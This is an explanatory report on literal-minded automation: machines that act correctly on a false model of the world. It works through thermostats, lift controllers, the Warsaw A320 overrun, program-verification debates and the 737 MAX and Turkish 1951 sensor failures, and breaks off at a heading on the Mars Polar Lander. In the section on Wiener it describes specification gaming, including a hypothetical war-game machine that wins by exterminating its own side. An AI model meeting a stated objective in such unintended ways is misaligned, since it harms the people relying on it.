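# Literal-minded automation: how systems act correctly on a mistaken model of the world

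## What it means for a machine to be literal-minded

Literal-minded automation is automation that cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. Such a system can fail by responding properly to circumstances that do not exist, as when a heating system warms a house that is already warm, or a car accelerates on an exit ramp because the lane ahead looks clear. The term comes from research on how people work with machines. David Woods, a professor of cognitive engineering at Ohio State University, has used it for more than twenty years. He credits the idea to Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods (2024) trace service outages, financial losses and fatal accidents to this failure, and argue that the risk grows as organisations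 give machines more power to act alone.

A system is being literal-minded when its action suits its internal model, the model is false in a way that matters to the action, and the system does not detect the error. The internal model is everything the system treats as true of its surroundings and its own state, whether a programmer wrote it in, a sensor supplied it, or the system estimated or learned it.

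Every model is false or incomplete somewhere, so the words "in a way that matters" need explaining. A thermostat, for example, has no information about the furniture and doesn't need any. A workable test is to replace the false value with the true one, leave the rest of the machine unchanged, and see whether the action changes. If it does, there is a model mismatch; otherwise the error is harmless, at least for that action.

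The definition also depends on whether the system detects the problem. A system that does so and hands over to a person may still end in disaster, but it fails in a different way. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Six months later, Greengard (2009) wrote in *Making Automation Work* that ice may have blocked the speed sensors. The aircraft reportedly transmitted a signal that its computers had lost track of its speed and that the autopilot and automatic thrust were off. On that account, the automation detected that it lacked speed information, and the crew then had to fly by hand through a storm.

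### The control loop

Engineers describe an automated system as a loop. A sensor measures a small part of the world, and the measurement updates the system's internal model. A decision rule uses the model to choose an action, the action changes the world, and the sensor measures again. The decision rule has access only to the model, so a fact that never reaches the model cannot affect what the machine does.

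A household has set its thermostat to 21°C. The thermostat is on a hallway wall near a draughty front door, where the air is four degrees colder than in the living room. When the living room is at 21°C, as the household wants, the sensor correctly measures the air around it as 17°C. The thermostat's internal model is a single number standing for the temperature of the house, and that number is now 17. Its rule is to run the boiler when the number is below 21, so it starts the boiler.

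A thermostat whose model puts the house at 17°C turns on the boiler, which is the right action for a house at that temperature. The house is actually at 21°C, but nothing in the thermostat registers the difference. The mismatch matters because the thermostat would have kept the boiler off if its model had held the correct value.

The boiler stops only when the thermostat in the draughty hallway reads 21°C, by which time the living room is at 25°C. If the setting is *s* and the draught holds the sensor *d* degrees below the room, the room settles at about *s* + *d*. The feedback works correctly, in that it brings the reading to the set value, but it doesn't correct the sensor's error as people often expect. The hallway display shows 21, so nothing looks wrong. On a still evening *d* shrinks and the problem disappears, which makes it harder to trace.

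The design wrongly assumes that the air at the sensor is as warm as the air where people sit. This is an environment assumption, a statement about the world that must be true for a correctly built machine to achieve its purpose. It may never have been written down.

The thermostat can't distinguish a cold house without a draught from a warm house with one, because both can produce a reading of 17. A device that has only that reading must act the same way in both houses, however sophisticated its decision rule. Checking how quickly the temperature climbs would not help much, since the hallway warms up along with everything else. A second sensor in the living room would help, because the thermostat could compare the two readings. It would then no longer be literal-minded about draughts, but it would still be literal-minded about a window that somebody had left open. Literal-mindedness is therefore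 relative to a kind of mismatch, and it makes little sense to ask whether a machine has got rid of it altogether.

The exit-ramp case has the same structure with more at stake. Donald Norman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, described it to Greengard. Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it behind other traffic. When the driver leaves the highway, there is suddenly no car in front, and the system speeds up. The lane ahead is empty, and speeding up would be the right response on a highway, but the car is now on a ramp.

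### Wiener's wishes and Woods's model

Woods usually dates the warning to *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which Wiener published in 1950 and revised heavily in 1954. Woods's definition of "literal-minded" differs somewhat from what Wiener meant by the word, at least in Wiener's later and fuller treatments.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) called magic "literal-minded". He had in mind tales like the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy sets a broom to fetching water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it, and "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. In Jacobs's story, a father wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, a man from the factory where his son works comes to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is offering £200 in consolation.

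Wiener retold the story in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he wrote that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected the same of automation, particularly of machines that learn. A machine playing a war game would pursue victory as its programmers had defined it, even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless they had included survival in the definition.

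The story of the paw illustrates literal-mindedness about instructions. The fault is in the wish, which left out something the father cared about more than money, rather than in a false model of the world.

Woods's version concerns the facts. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) proposed Norbert's Contrast: artificial agents are "literal minded and disconnected from the world", while people are sensitive to context and have a stake in how things turn out. The disconnection is new. Woods presented these as starting points that people and computers tend to return to without continued outside effort. *Joint cognitive systems* (Woods and Hollnagel, 2006), a book about recurring patterns in how people and technology work together, developed the idea further. Dekker and Woods cite it for the point that a machine can do the right thing for its model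 of the world while it is in a different world. By 2024 this formula had become the definition at the head of this section. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) applied it to AI agents almost word for word and still credited it to Wiener (1950).

People also act on false models, so the contrast with machines does not always hold. Greengard mentions motorists who followed a navigation system's directions off a cliff or into oncoming traffic, when a glance at the road would have shown the error. Unlike the thermostat, though, people usually have another source of information they could have used to correct the error.

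One of Wiener's own examples can illustrate both senses. In the 1960 article, he imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In his version, the owner asked for bottles when he wanted money, so the program would have kept producing even with perfect information about the market. If the owner had instead asked for profit, but the program used last year's sales figures and demand had since collapsed, the warehouse would still have filled up. A better instruction would have saved the owner in the original story, but in the altered one the instruction is already right, and no rewording of it would give the program current sales figures.

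Wiener partly recognized the altered case, though he didn't name it separately. In *God and Golem* he complained that the rules of war games "never catch up with the facts of the real situation", and that nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons. A machine that learned from such games would have learned somebody's conjecture. In 1960 he had pointed out that experience of real war would be no better to learn from, because the techniques would have changed radically by the time enough of it had accumulated. He also noticed that the checkers programs of his day, which could beat the people who programmed them, were clumsy in the end game because they used one strategy throughout, and it was no longer quite relevant once the board was nearly empty.

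Wiener had both ideas but used "literal-minded" mainly for how machines follow instructions. Since Woods, the term has described a machine that cannot distinguish its model of the world from the world itself, and the rest of this report uses it in that sense. AI researchers call much of what Wiener described "specification gaming", in which a system meets its stated objective in a way that its designers did not intend.

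### Bugs, broken parts and human error

A literal-minded failure can happen without a bug, a broken part or somebody's mistake, the causes people look for after an accident. A thermostat can fail this way even when its program is correct, its sensor is accurate, and the household chose the temperature it wanted.

Woods made this point to Greengard about the Washington Metro crash of 22 June 2009, in which one train ran into another, killing nine people and injuring 80. "The automation system functioned as it was designed," he said, but the engineers had not envisioned the situation. He was speaking months after the crash, when wet leaves on the track were a suspected cause. Federal investigators later found an equipment fault instead. Track-circuit equipment had stopped detecting the train ahead, so the control system kept sending speed commands to the train behind as though the line were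 clear.

But Woods's point still holds, in an altered form, after the correction. Apart from the faulty circuit, the system did what it should do on an empty track, and it did not stop the second train when the one ahead dropped out of its model. A failed sensor is an obvious way for something false to enter the model, as is a coding error that converts a measurement wrongly or an operator who types the wrong figure. This is why literal-minded failures so often involve one of these familiar faults. The fault makes the model false, and the machine, being literal-minded, then acts on it without any check, so one accident can involve both. Many faults don't involve literal-mindedness at all. When a cable snaps and the motor stops, for example, the machine has not taken a well-chosen action based on a false model.

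Human error is the hardest of these to keep separate, because blame is at stake. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and the physician Richard Cook described a pattern they found in aviation, industry, transport and medicine. After a failure, the interested parties say that unreliable individuals undermined a system that otherwise "worked as designed", and the search for causes tends to stop there. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Greengard that "there is no such thing as operator error". That seems too strong, since someone who enters the wrong figure has made an error in the ordinary sense. But if a system working as designed lets one wrong figure cause a crash without querying it, the design is also at fault.

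People make the same defence when they count only the software as "the automation". In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software acted on false readings from a single sensor. Dekker and Woods observed that many people afterwards maintained that the automation had not failed, since the sensor was not part of it.

### Authority and silence

An overheated living room costs a little money, but other mismatches between a system's model and the world can do more harm. The possible harm depends largely on the system's authority, which is its power to act without a person's approval or against a person's input. The word "strong" in Dekker and Woods's title refers to this authority. For example, a false reading is a nuisance if it only lights a warning lamp, but it can kill people if it causes the system to move an airliner's tail.

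"Silent" refers to poor observability, meaning that the people in charge cannot easily see what the system is doing, why, or what it will do next. At worst the result is a silent failure, which produces no alarm or other clear sign while it develops. Literal-minded systems are prone to this because their alarms depend on the same model as their other actions, so a model that wrongly shows a normal situation does not trigger them.

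Wiener worried about both. He wrote in 1964 that he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over when he saw a tree coming. A handle only helps someone who can see the tree, a difficulty Wiener had already addressed in his 1960 article. There he compared the supervisor of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. The owner of the bottle factory could have stopped production on any day, but he lacked the information that would have made him want to.

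The person supervising the automation also has a model, which can be wrong too. Woods distinguishes the automation's model, the changing world, and the person's model of both, and any of these may not match the others. A person may share the machine's error, or may be right about the world and wrong about the machine. For example, a householder who comes home to a living room at 25°C knows that it is too hot, but when she sees that the thermostat shows 21, she wrongly concludes that the boiler is broken and calls someone to repair it.

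## Why a correct program can still do the wrong thing

The thermostat in the draughty hallway had no bug. A programmer could prove mathematically that it always starts the boiler when the reading is below the setting, and the living room would still reach 25°C. People who write software for lifts, aircraft and radiotherapy machines have seen this kind of failure often enough to want an exact account of it. Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, worked one out in the 1990s with the computer scientist Pamela Zave, and university courses now commonly teach it.

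### What a machine needs from the world

A customer who buys a lift controller wants the lift to come when somebody presses the button. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, calls this the requirement, or R. R describes floors, shafts and passengers, but the controller has contact with very little of that. The controller can switch the motor on and off, set the motor's direction, and read a sensor at each floor. The specification, S, describes only how the controller must respond at those points of contact, so a programmer can build it from S alone.

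But S doesn't bring the lift to the floor by itself. If the rule is to stop the motor when the sensor at the requested floor comes on, somebody has to know where the car is at that moment and how far it will travel afterwards. Such facts make up E, the environment assumptions, which are supposed to hold whatever the controller does. In Jackson's example, the sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. It comes to rest a quarter of an inch low, which is close enough. Jackson writes the relation as

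E, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from E and S. He insists that it must follow with no further knowledge of the environment. If the engineers need one more fact about the lift to reach R, that fact belongs in E, where people can see it and dispute it.

Suppose the brake wears and the car coasts 12 inches. It stops 3.75 inches above the floor, and a passenger trips. The controller still satisfies S, and a proof of that would still be valid. But E is now false, so the deduction no longer guarantees anything. A false assumption doesn't always cause a failure, so it can go unnoticed for years. If the car coasted 8.2 inches, for example, E would also be false, but the car would stop closer to level than before.

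Some assumptions are much less reliable than the physics of a coasting lift. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, describes an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up. The design assumes that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator, and always when they do. But starting the air conditioning also makes the engine speed up, so a car with faultless software could release its brake when the driver doesn't want to move.

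Teaching slides from MIT distinguish two checks that people easily confuse: whether the assumptions (E) and the specification (S) together yield the requirement, and whether the machine meets the specification. Formal verification of a program normally means the second check. It is a mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking the steps, that the program meets S in every case S covers, whereas testing tries only some of those cases. The proof does not involve E, except for whatever it assumes about the computer itself.

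The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought this separation was a virtue. He wanted the specification to act as a "logical 'firewall'" between whether a program is correct and whether anybody would like what it does. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, rejects the idea for any system that acts on the physical world. He argues that a radiotherapy machine succeeds if patients get the right dose in the right place, and that nobody can find that out by examining the software. The firewall also creates a practical problem, because a programmer who sees only S can't notice that E is false.

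### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

A Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an earth bank 90 metres beyond it. The pilot in command and one of the 64 passengers died. The Polish investigators' report, available online in a transcription from the University of Bielefeld (1996), describes the landing second by second.

An A320 slows down on the runway with spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and cut their lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either could cause a crash if it deployed in flight, so automatic systems kept both locked until sensors indicated a landing, and the crew could not override the lock.

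The evidence required for the reversers was compression of the shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers required either that compression or wheels turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h) on both sides. The wheel brakes worked once the wheels on both sides had reached 80% of a reference speed calculated by the brake computer.

The spoilers and reversers had to stay shut in the air and open on the ground when the crew wanted them. The sensor test met the first requirement well, since an aircraft can hardly put 6.3 tonnes on each leg without a runway underneath it. For the second, the design assumed that a landed aircraft would press down on both legs or at least spin the wheels on both sides. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the false assumption was that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway, which fails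 when tyres aquaplane, or slide on a layer of water. His account explains the wheel-speed test but leaves out the shock absorber test, which was the only way to enable reverse thrust.

The pilot banked to the right against a crosswind, and the right wheels touched first.

| Seconds after right wheels touched | Metres past start of runway | Ground speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 170 | Right main wheels touch |
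| 3 | 1,028 | 164 | Nose wheel touches |
| 4 | 1,113 | 164 | Crew select full reverse |
| 9 | 1,525 | 154 | Left shock absorber compresses |
| 11 | 1,680 | 148 | Spoilers fully open |
| about 13 | about 1,830 | 136 | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | 132 | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | 72 | Aircraft leaves the runway |
| 34 | 2,890 | 58 | Aircraft hits the bank |

For nine seconds the spoilers and reversers stayed shut, as they should in flight, although the aircraft was rolling on its right wheels and then on its nose wheel as well. In that time it used up 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway. The pilot tried the brakes at first contact, found that they did nothing and asked his colleague to help. While the automation wrongly treated the aircraft as still in flight, the bump of the right wheels had led the crew to believe, also wrongly, that both sides were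 down, according to the Polish report.

The aeronautical engineer Clive Leyman reconstructed the run from the published data and showed that the one-wheel landing was only part of the trouble. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996), he estimated that at an airspeed of 152 knots the wings were still carrying 51.5 of the aircraft's 58.8 tonnes. The remaining 7.3 tonnes could compress one shock absorber, but compressing two took 12.6 tonnes. He calculated that even with the wings level, the system would have been delayed about four seconds while the aircraft slowed down. He also thought the right tyres were aquaplaning from the start, so the wheel-speed test would not have helped.

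Leyman estimated that the aircraft needed about 3,160 metres from the start of the runway to stop. Without the delay in the spoilers and brakes, he calculated, it would have needed 2,745 metres and would just have stopped on the 2,800-metre runway. That margin is thin, because the calculation relies partly on estimated aerodynamics. According to Leyman, the later A330 and A340 need only one main gear and the nose wheel on the ground to register a landing. The aircraft at Warsaw would have met that condition after three seconds.

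The software was only one factor in the accident. The investigators gave the cause as "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew", and said the aircraft's design and limited guidance on landing distances had influenced what the crew did. The crew had added 20 knots to their approach speed for wind shear, a sudden change of wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. At 50 feet they were flying nearly 30 knots above the recommended minimum for the approach. At touchdown they had a tailwind of about 18 knots, against a limit of 10, and their instruments displayed it. They could have abandoned the landing and gone round. The tower's wind data was also late, and three of the four main tyres were badly worn.

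Leyman's calculations support the investigators on speed. If the airspeed and tailwind had been within Lufthansa's limits, he calculated, both shock absorbers would have compressed promptly in a level landing and the aircraft would have stopped in 2,225 metres. Eliminating aquaplaning alone would have cut the stopping distance to around 2,350 metres. Any one of several corrections would have saved the flight, and he saw little point in singling one out.

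His analysis also quantifies the assumption about the environment. He found that the braking logic worked as long as the aircraft arrived no more than 23 knots above its normal approach speed. Airbus told pilots to add at most 15 knots for wind shear, which left a margin of 8 knots. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20, which left only 3, and gusts might exceed that. An airline could thus use up most of the braking software's safety margin by changing a figure in its manual, with no change to the code.

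The manual's wording was also ambiguous. *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System* (Ladkin, 1995) reproduces the page on the spoilers, which describes them as extending "At MLG touch down" (MLG is the main landing gear). A pilot with one set of main wheels on the runway could reasonably think that this had happened, but the aircraft's logic defined touchdown as a specified load on each of two legs. Jackson recommends that engineers write down how to recognise what each basic term refers to in the world, and he cites the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island as an example of what can happen otherwise. A control-panel light there indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the light depended on the current to the electromagnet that worked the valve and not on the valve's position.

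The investigators recorded that the A320 was serviceable, and nothing in their findings suggests that its braking logic departed from its design. Ladkin noted that the certification rules for flight-control software at the time didn't require mathematical proof. Even if Airbus had proved that the software matched its design, the aircraft would still have gone off the runway.

### The moon over Greenland

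Eight years before Warsaw, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that this is a limit on proofs in general. He was speaking to doctors at a symposium on accidental nuclear war, when the United States was planning a missile defence that computers would have to run. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm.

According to one account based on press reports, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated on 5 October 1960 that a large force of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The moon had risen, and the station's radar signals were bouncing off it. The people who met to assess the threat had reasons to be sceptical. The system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York. They did not order a counter-attack.

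Smith thought the alarm would have happened even if somebody had proved the program correct. He argued that before people can write a program, they have to settle on a model of the problem, which includes a few features of the world and leaves out the rest. Traffic lights, for example, may use a model in which a vehicle is a certain quantity of metal over a detector in the road, so a cyclist can wait a long time for a green light. The program and its specification are both written in terms of the model, and a proof of correctness shows that the two agree. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

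Logicians have a precise theory of how a program or a sentence relates to a model, but Smith said "we have no theory" of how the model relates to the world. At Thule, the specification and the program could both have left out the moon and still agreed with each other. The program's actions affect the actual world, including whatever the model omits, as when a drug goes into an actual patient.

Smith distinguished this from a second problem, in which a proved program meets a specification that leaves out part of what the person wanted. If someone asks for two numbers whose product is 14, a program may correctly return 1 and 14, even though the person wanted 2 and 7 and forgot to exclude the trivial answer. Wiener made the same complaint about wishes. The moonrise alarm was instead a mistake about the world, since everybody agreed on what the radar station was for.

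He did not think simulation could solve this problem. A simulated attack comes from somebody's model of an attack, so it tests the program against the model a second time. (In another false alarm he mentions, a training tape of a simulated attack was mistaken for a real one.) People come to trust most software after it has built up a record of working in actual use, where some failures are tolerable. Nobody could get such a record for a defence against an all-out nuclear strike.

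### Ladkin's reply

Peter Ladkin, the computer scientist who transcribed the Warsaw report, thought Smith had claimed too much. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) accepts that proving a program correct doesn't guarantee that it does what people intend, but adds that nearly everyone in the field already knew this. He disputes that every program rests on the kind of model Smith's argument needs.

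Ladkin uses the term "facsimile" for a separate object that resembles the real thing in some respects but not others, such as a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. A program that controls a patient's drugs needs something similar, because somebody has to approximate how the body reacts. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers needs no facsimile because its specification is about numbers, and a proof can settle whether the program is correct, provided that the chip works. Ladkin argues that some facts about physical things need no facsimile either. On one philosophical view, the number five is present in a bowl of five oranges, so a person who counts them is describing the bowl itself.

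Ladkin's other main argument borrows from Bishop Berkeley's eighteenth-century objection to John Locke. On a common reading, Locke held that people perceive only ideas in their heads, which objects outside somehow cause. Berkeley objected that nobody could then check whether an idea resembled its object. Ladkin applies the same objection to Smith. If engineers knew the world only through models, they could never tell a good model from a bad one. But they can, at least sometimes, so they must have some access to the world itself, and they could put what they find directly into the specification.

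He also objects to Smith's remark that abstraction "does a certain amount of violence" to its subject. He points out that the statement "my jacket is red" is no less true because it leaves out the jacket's size and buttons.

Ladkin's reply succeeds against the claim that no system can ever have a proof of correctness. The divisor program is a counterexample, and Smith partly concedes the point when he allows that mathematics has little trouble with the relation between model and world. But the counterexamples are mostly mathematical. Ladkin himself accepts that Smith's argument applies to the drug dispenser and the missile-warning system, and he calls requirements "the logical weak point" of a computer system.

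The argument from Berkeley shows less than it seems to. Airbus engineers could inspect a wet runway whenever they liked, but the braking logic depended on a statement about every landing the aircraft would ever make, including landings in combinations of weather and speed that nobody had yet tried. Direct access to the world lets people check the cases they think of. Those checks can reveal that such a general statement is false, as the Warsaw accident did, but they can't establish in advance that it is true.

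A list of missiles can be accurate even if it omits the moon. But a warning system also uses a rule to infer missiles from radar echoes, and that rule is sound only if other things don't return similar echoes. Leaving the moon out of the system's model therefore amounts to a false claim that the moon doesn't return such echoes.

Jackson's notation is consistent with what is right in both positions. E is a set of statements that are true or false of lifts and runways, as Ladkin would want, so the notation does not require Smith's view that a model always stands between a program and the world. Smith's conclusion still holds, though, because no proof about the program establishes E. Ladkin comes close to this point when he discusses failing hardware and fallible operators. He suggests proving conditional statements, for example that the system behaves properly if the operator follows the procedures.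 Such a proof can be rigorous, but somebody still has to find out whether the condition holds.

### Longer proofs

In 1985, by Smith's estimate, researchers could prove the correctness of programs of up to several hundred lines, while the planned missile defence would need at least ten million. He also saw no reason to expect methods that worked on small programs to work on vast ones, though he did not say the gap was unbridgeable. Eleven years later, Ladkin knew of no good argument that such methods would fail on large programs, and remained agnostic.

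Later work has removed much of the reason for that doubt. By 2009 a team in Australia had proved correct the core of an operating system, seL4, which had nearly 9,000 lines of code. The work took about 20 person-years. Such proofs have been rare because they take so much labour, but that labour is shrinking now that AI models can also write machine-checkable proofs. Many of the properties that people prove about software are limited, such as that a program cannot crash with a memory error.

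None of this affects the argument about models. A program's use of memory is internal to the computer, so checking it requires only one assumption about the environment: that the chip works as its makers describe. The assumptions behind a braking system cover rain, tyre wear, crosswinds and an airline's advice to its pilots. An AI system might now prove with little effort that an A320's reversers never deploy unless both shock absorbers are compressed. That was already true at Warsaw, where the reversers did not deploy until both were compressed.

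Proof can help indirectly, as Smith acknowledged, because attempting it forces people to write down their model, E. They can then ask what could make each statement in it false, which is the idea behind hazard analysis. Van Lamsweerde links the handbrake to the air conditioning this way. The method requires people who know the setting, and *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey, still describes checking requirements as highly dependent on such knowledge. For example, a logician has no reason to object to the statement that an aircraft on the runway carries at least 6.3 tonnes on each main leg, but an aerodynamicist would ask how fast it was going, because lift takes weight off the wheels.

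## When a machine believes a bad sensor or rejects a good one

Almost every automated system relies on the environment assumption that its sensor readings are right. Engineers know that this assumption sometimes fails, because vanes bend, altimeters stick, and a craft sometimes rotates faster than its gyroscopes can measure. If the software acts on every reading, a broken sensor can send the aircraft off course, but if it discards readings that look suspicious, it may discard a correct one. Both errors have caused aircraft and spacecraft to crash.

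### Predict, compare, accept or reject

Vehicles that steer themselves often act on a state estimate rather than on raw sensor readings. This estimate is the software's running best guess at quantities such as position, speed and orientation. The usual estimation method, of which the Kalman filter is the best-known version, repeats a short cycle many times during a flight.

The cycle starts with a prediction. If the last estimate put a lander at 2,050 m, descending at 50 m per second, the software predicts that it will be at 2,000 m one second later. The software also tracks the prediction's standard deviation, a measure of how far off it is likely to be. If that figure is right and the errors follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of predictions fall within one standard deviation of the truth, and about 997 in 1,000 fall within three.

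A new reading then arrives, and the software measures how surprising it is:

surprise = |reading − prediction| / √(*p*² + *r*²)

Here *p* and *r* are the standard deviations of the prediction and the sensor. If the surprise is below a chosen limit, often around 3, the software accepts the reading and moves its estimate towards it by the fraction *p*² / (*p*² + *r*²). The estimate therefore moves further when the prediction is less certain. If the surprise is above the limit, the software discards the reading and keeps its prediction.

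Suppose the lander's software predicts an altitude of 2,000 m with a standard deviation of 50 m. The altimeter, which is accurate to about 10 m, correctly reads 5,000 m. The gap of 3,000 m is about 59 standard deviations when both uncertainties are combined. By the software's figures, a working altimeter would never produce such a reading, so the software rejects it. If the software's stated uncertainty had been 1,500 m, the same gap would have been only 2 standard deviations. The software would have accepted the reading and moved its estimate to within a metre of 5,000 m.

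The altimeter works equally well in both versions, and only the stated confidence differs. The 50 m figure is a claim about the world, and may depend, for example, on the ground below being fairly level. A surprise of 59 is overwhelming evidence that something is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the fault is in the reading or the prediction, and the designer decided in advance to blame the reading.

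The software can recover from rejecting one correct reading. A well-designed filter increases its stated uncertainty while it goes without readings, and in this example the altimeter would pass the test again once *p* had grown to about 1,000 m. But if *p* grows too slowly, the software can keep rejecting correct readings for the rest of the flight.

### One vane on the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, each after its software accepted a false sensor reading without checking it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Bishoftu on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

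The reading was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which made the control column feel lighter than it should at high angles of attack. Learmount explains in *Max to the skies again* that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to restore the heavier feel as a cue to the pilot. When the angle passed a threshold in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

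The aircraft had a vane on each side of its nose to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, Boeing's analysis had rated the function as not hazardous, and the company had long used a single sensor for such functions without trouble. During development, Boeing raised the maximum stabiliser movement per MCAS command from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but the system still used one sensor at a time. An international review of the certification, summarised by Learmount, found that Boeing and the American regulator had not explored the possible effects of erroneous inputs.

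The day before the Lion Air crash, mechanics fitted a replacement left vane that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight the nose kept going down, until the crew switched off the electric motor that drives the stabiliser and continued to Jakarta by hand. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, records in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete. Nobody corrected the fault, and the aircraft took off again the next morning with a different crew.

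Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down, for up to about nine seconds at a time. The captain could stop it by pressing the trim switches on his control column, which moved the stabiliser back. But this also reset the system. Five seconds after he released the switches, the measured angle was still too high, so MCAS started another push. He countered these pushes more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

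The software lowered the nose, which is the correct response to an imminent stall, but the aircraft was not about to stall. The same software would have left the stabiliser alone if it had used the reading from the right vane instead of the left. Repetition made the mistake far worse, because the software used the same false reading for each push and did not adjust when a pilot kept reversing its commands.

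The pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that the Indonesian investigators listed this lack of information among the causes, along with design errors. The false angle also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and warnings that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. The crew got no alert that the vanes disagreed, because that alert came only as a purchase option, according to Aviation Today (2020). Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise any unwanted movement of the stabiliser within seconds and follow an existing checklist. The previous day's crew had eventually done so, but with help from a third pilot in the cockpit.

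Boeing had given every operator of the MAX information about MCAS four months before the Ethiopian crash, according to the NTSB, the American accident investigation board. Shortly after the Ethiopian aircraft took off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, far beyond the angle at which the wing would stall, while the right vane's stayed near 15. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked the left vane off. This crew did switch off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

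The Ethiopian and American investigators disagreed about what to blame. The Ethiopian report blamed MCAS and the false data, and Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* criticised it for neglecting what the pilots did. The NTSB accepted that MCAS had forced the nose down, but argued that the crew had mismanaged trim and thrust and could have recovered by using existing procedures, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The dispute matters more for pilot training than for the software, which on either account acted on a physically absurd angle while a correct one was available from the sensor on the other side of the nose.

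Boeing says the redesigned MCAS turns on only if both vanes agree to within 5.5 degrees, and responds only once to an erroneous angle. Its total effect also stays within a limit that a pilot can overcome with the control column alone. The vanes on either accident flight would have failed the agreement test by a wide margin. The regulator also required a working disagreement alert and simulator training on MCAS failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020). Experts who had played no part in the original certification reviewed the changes.

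With only two vanes, the software still can't determine which one is wrong. It doesn't need to, because a 737 can fly safely without MCAS, and it is reasonable to turn MCAS off when the vanes disagree. The other changes limit the harm if the check fails, for example because both vanes have frozen at the same wrong angle.

### Minus eight feet over Amsterdam

Boeing had seen a similar failure on an earlier 737. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport with its autopilot and autothrottle on. The autothrottle, which sets engine power, used the height reading from the left of two radio altimeters. When the plane was at about 1,950 feet, that reading changed to −8 feet. The autothrottle cut the engines to idle, as it normally would below 27 feet, just before touchdown.

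The autopilot was meanwhile following a radio beam down to the runway. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, it kept raising the nose to stay on the beam as the aircraft slowed, so the flight path looked normal. Air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, so it had to descend to meet the beam, and the pilots would have expected low power. FlightGlobal's *Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 stalled as faulty altimeter triggered thrust cut* reports the investigators' view that this kept the crew from noticing the reduced thrust. The crew applied thrust only when the stall warning went off, just below 500 feet. Nine people died (Dutch Safety Board, 2010).

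The right altimeter was working, and the left one's reading had dropped nearly 2,000 feet in an instant, a sign that it had failed, since no airliner descends that fast. The autothrottle did not compare the left altimeter's reading with the right one's or with the left one's earlier readings. Albright, a pilot who has analysed the accident, writes that Boeing knew a faulty altimeter could cut the thrust in flight, and reasoned that the cockpit had enough warnings to alert the crew. Like the later assumption about MCAS, this made the pilots the only check on a false reading.

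### The Mars Polar Lander's memory

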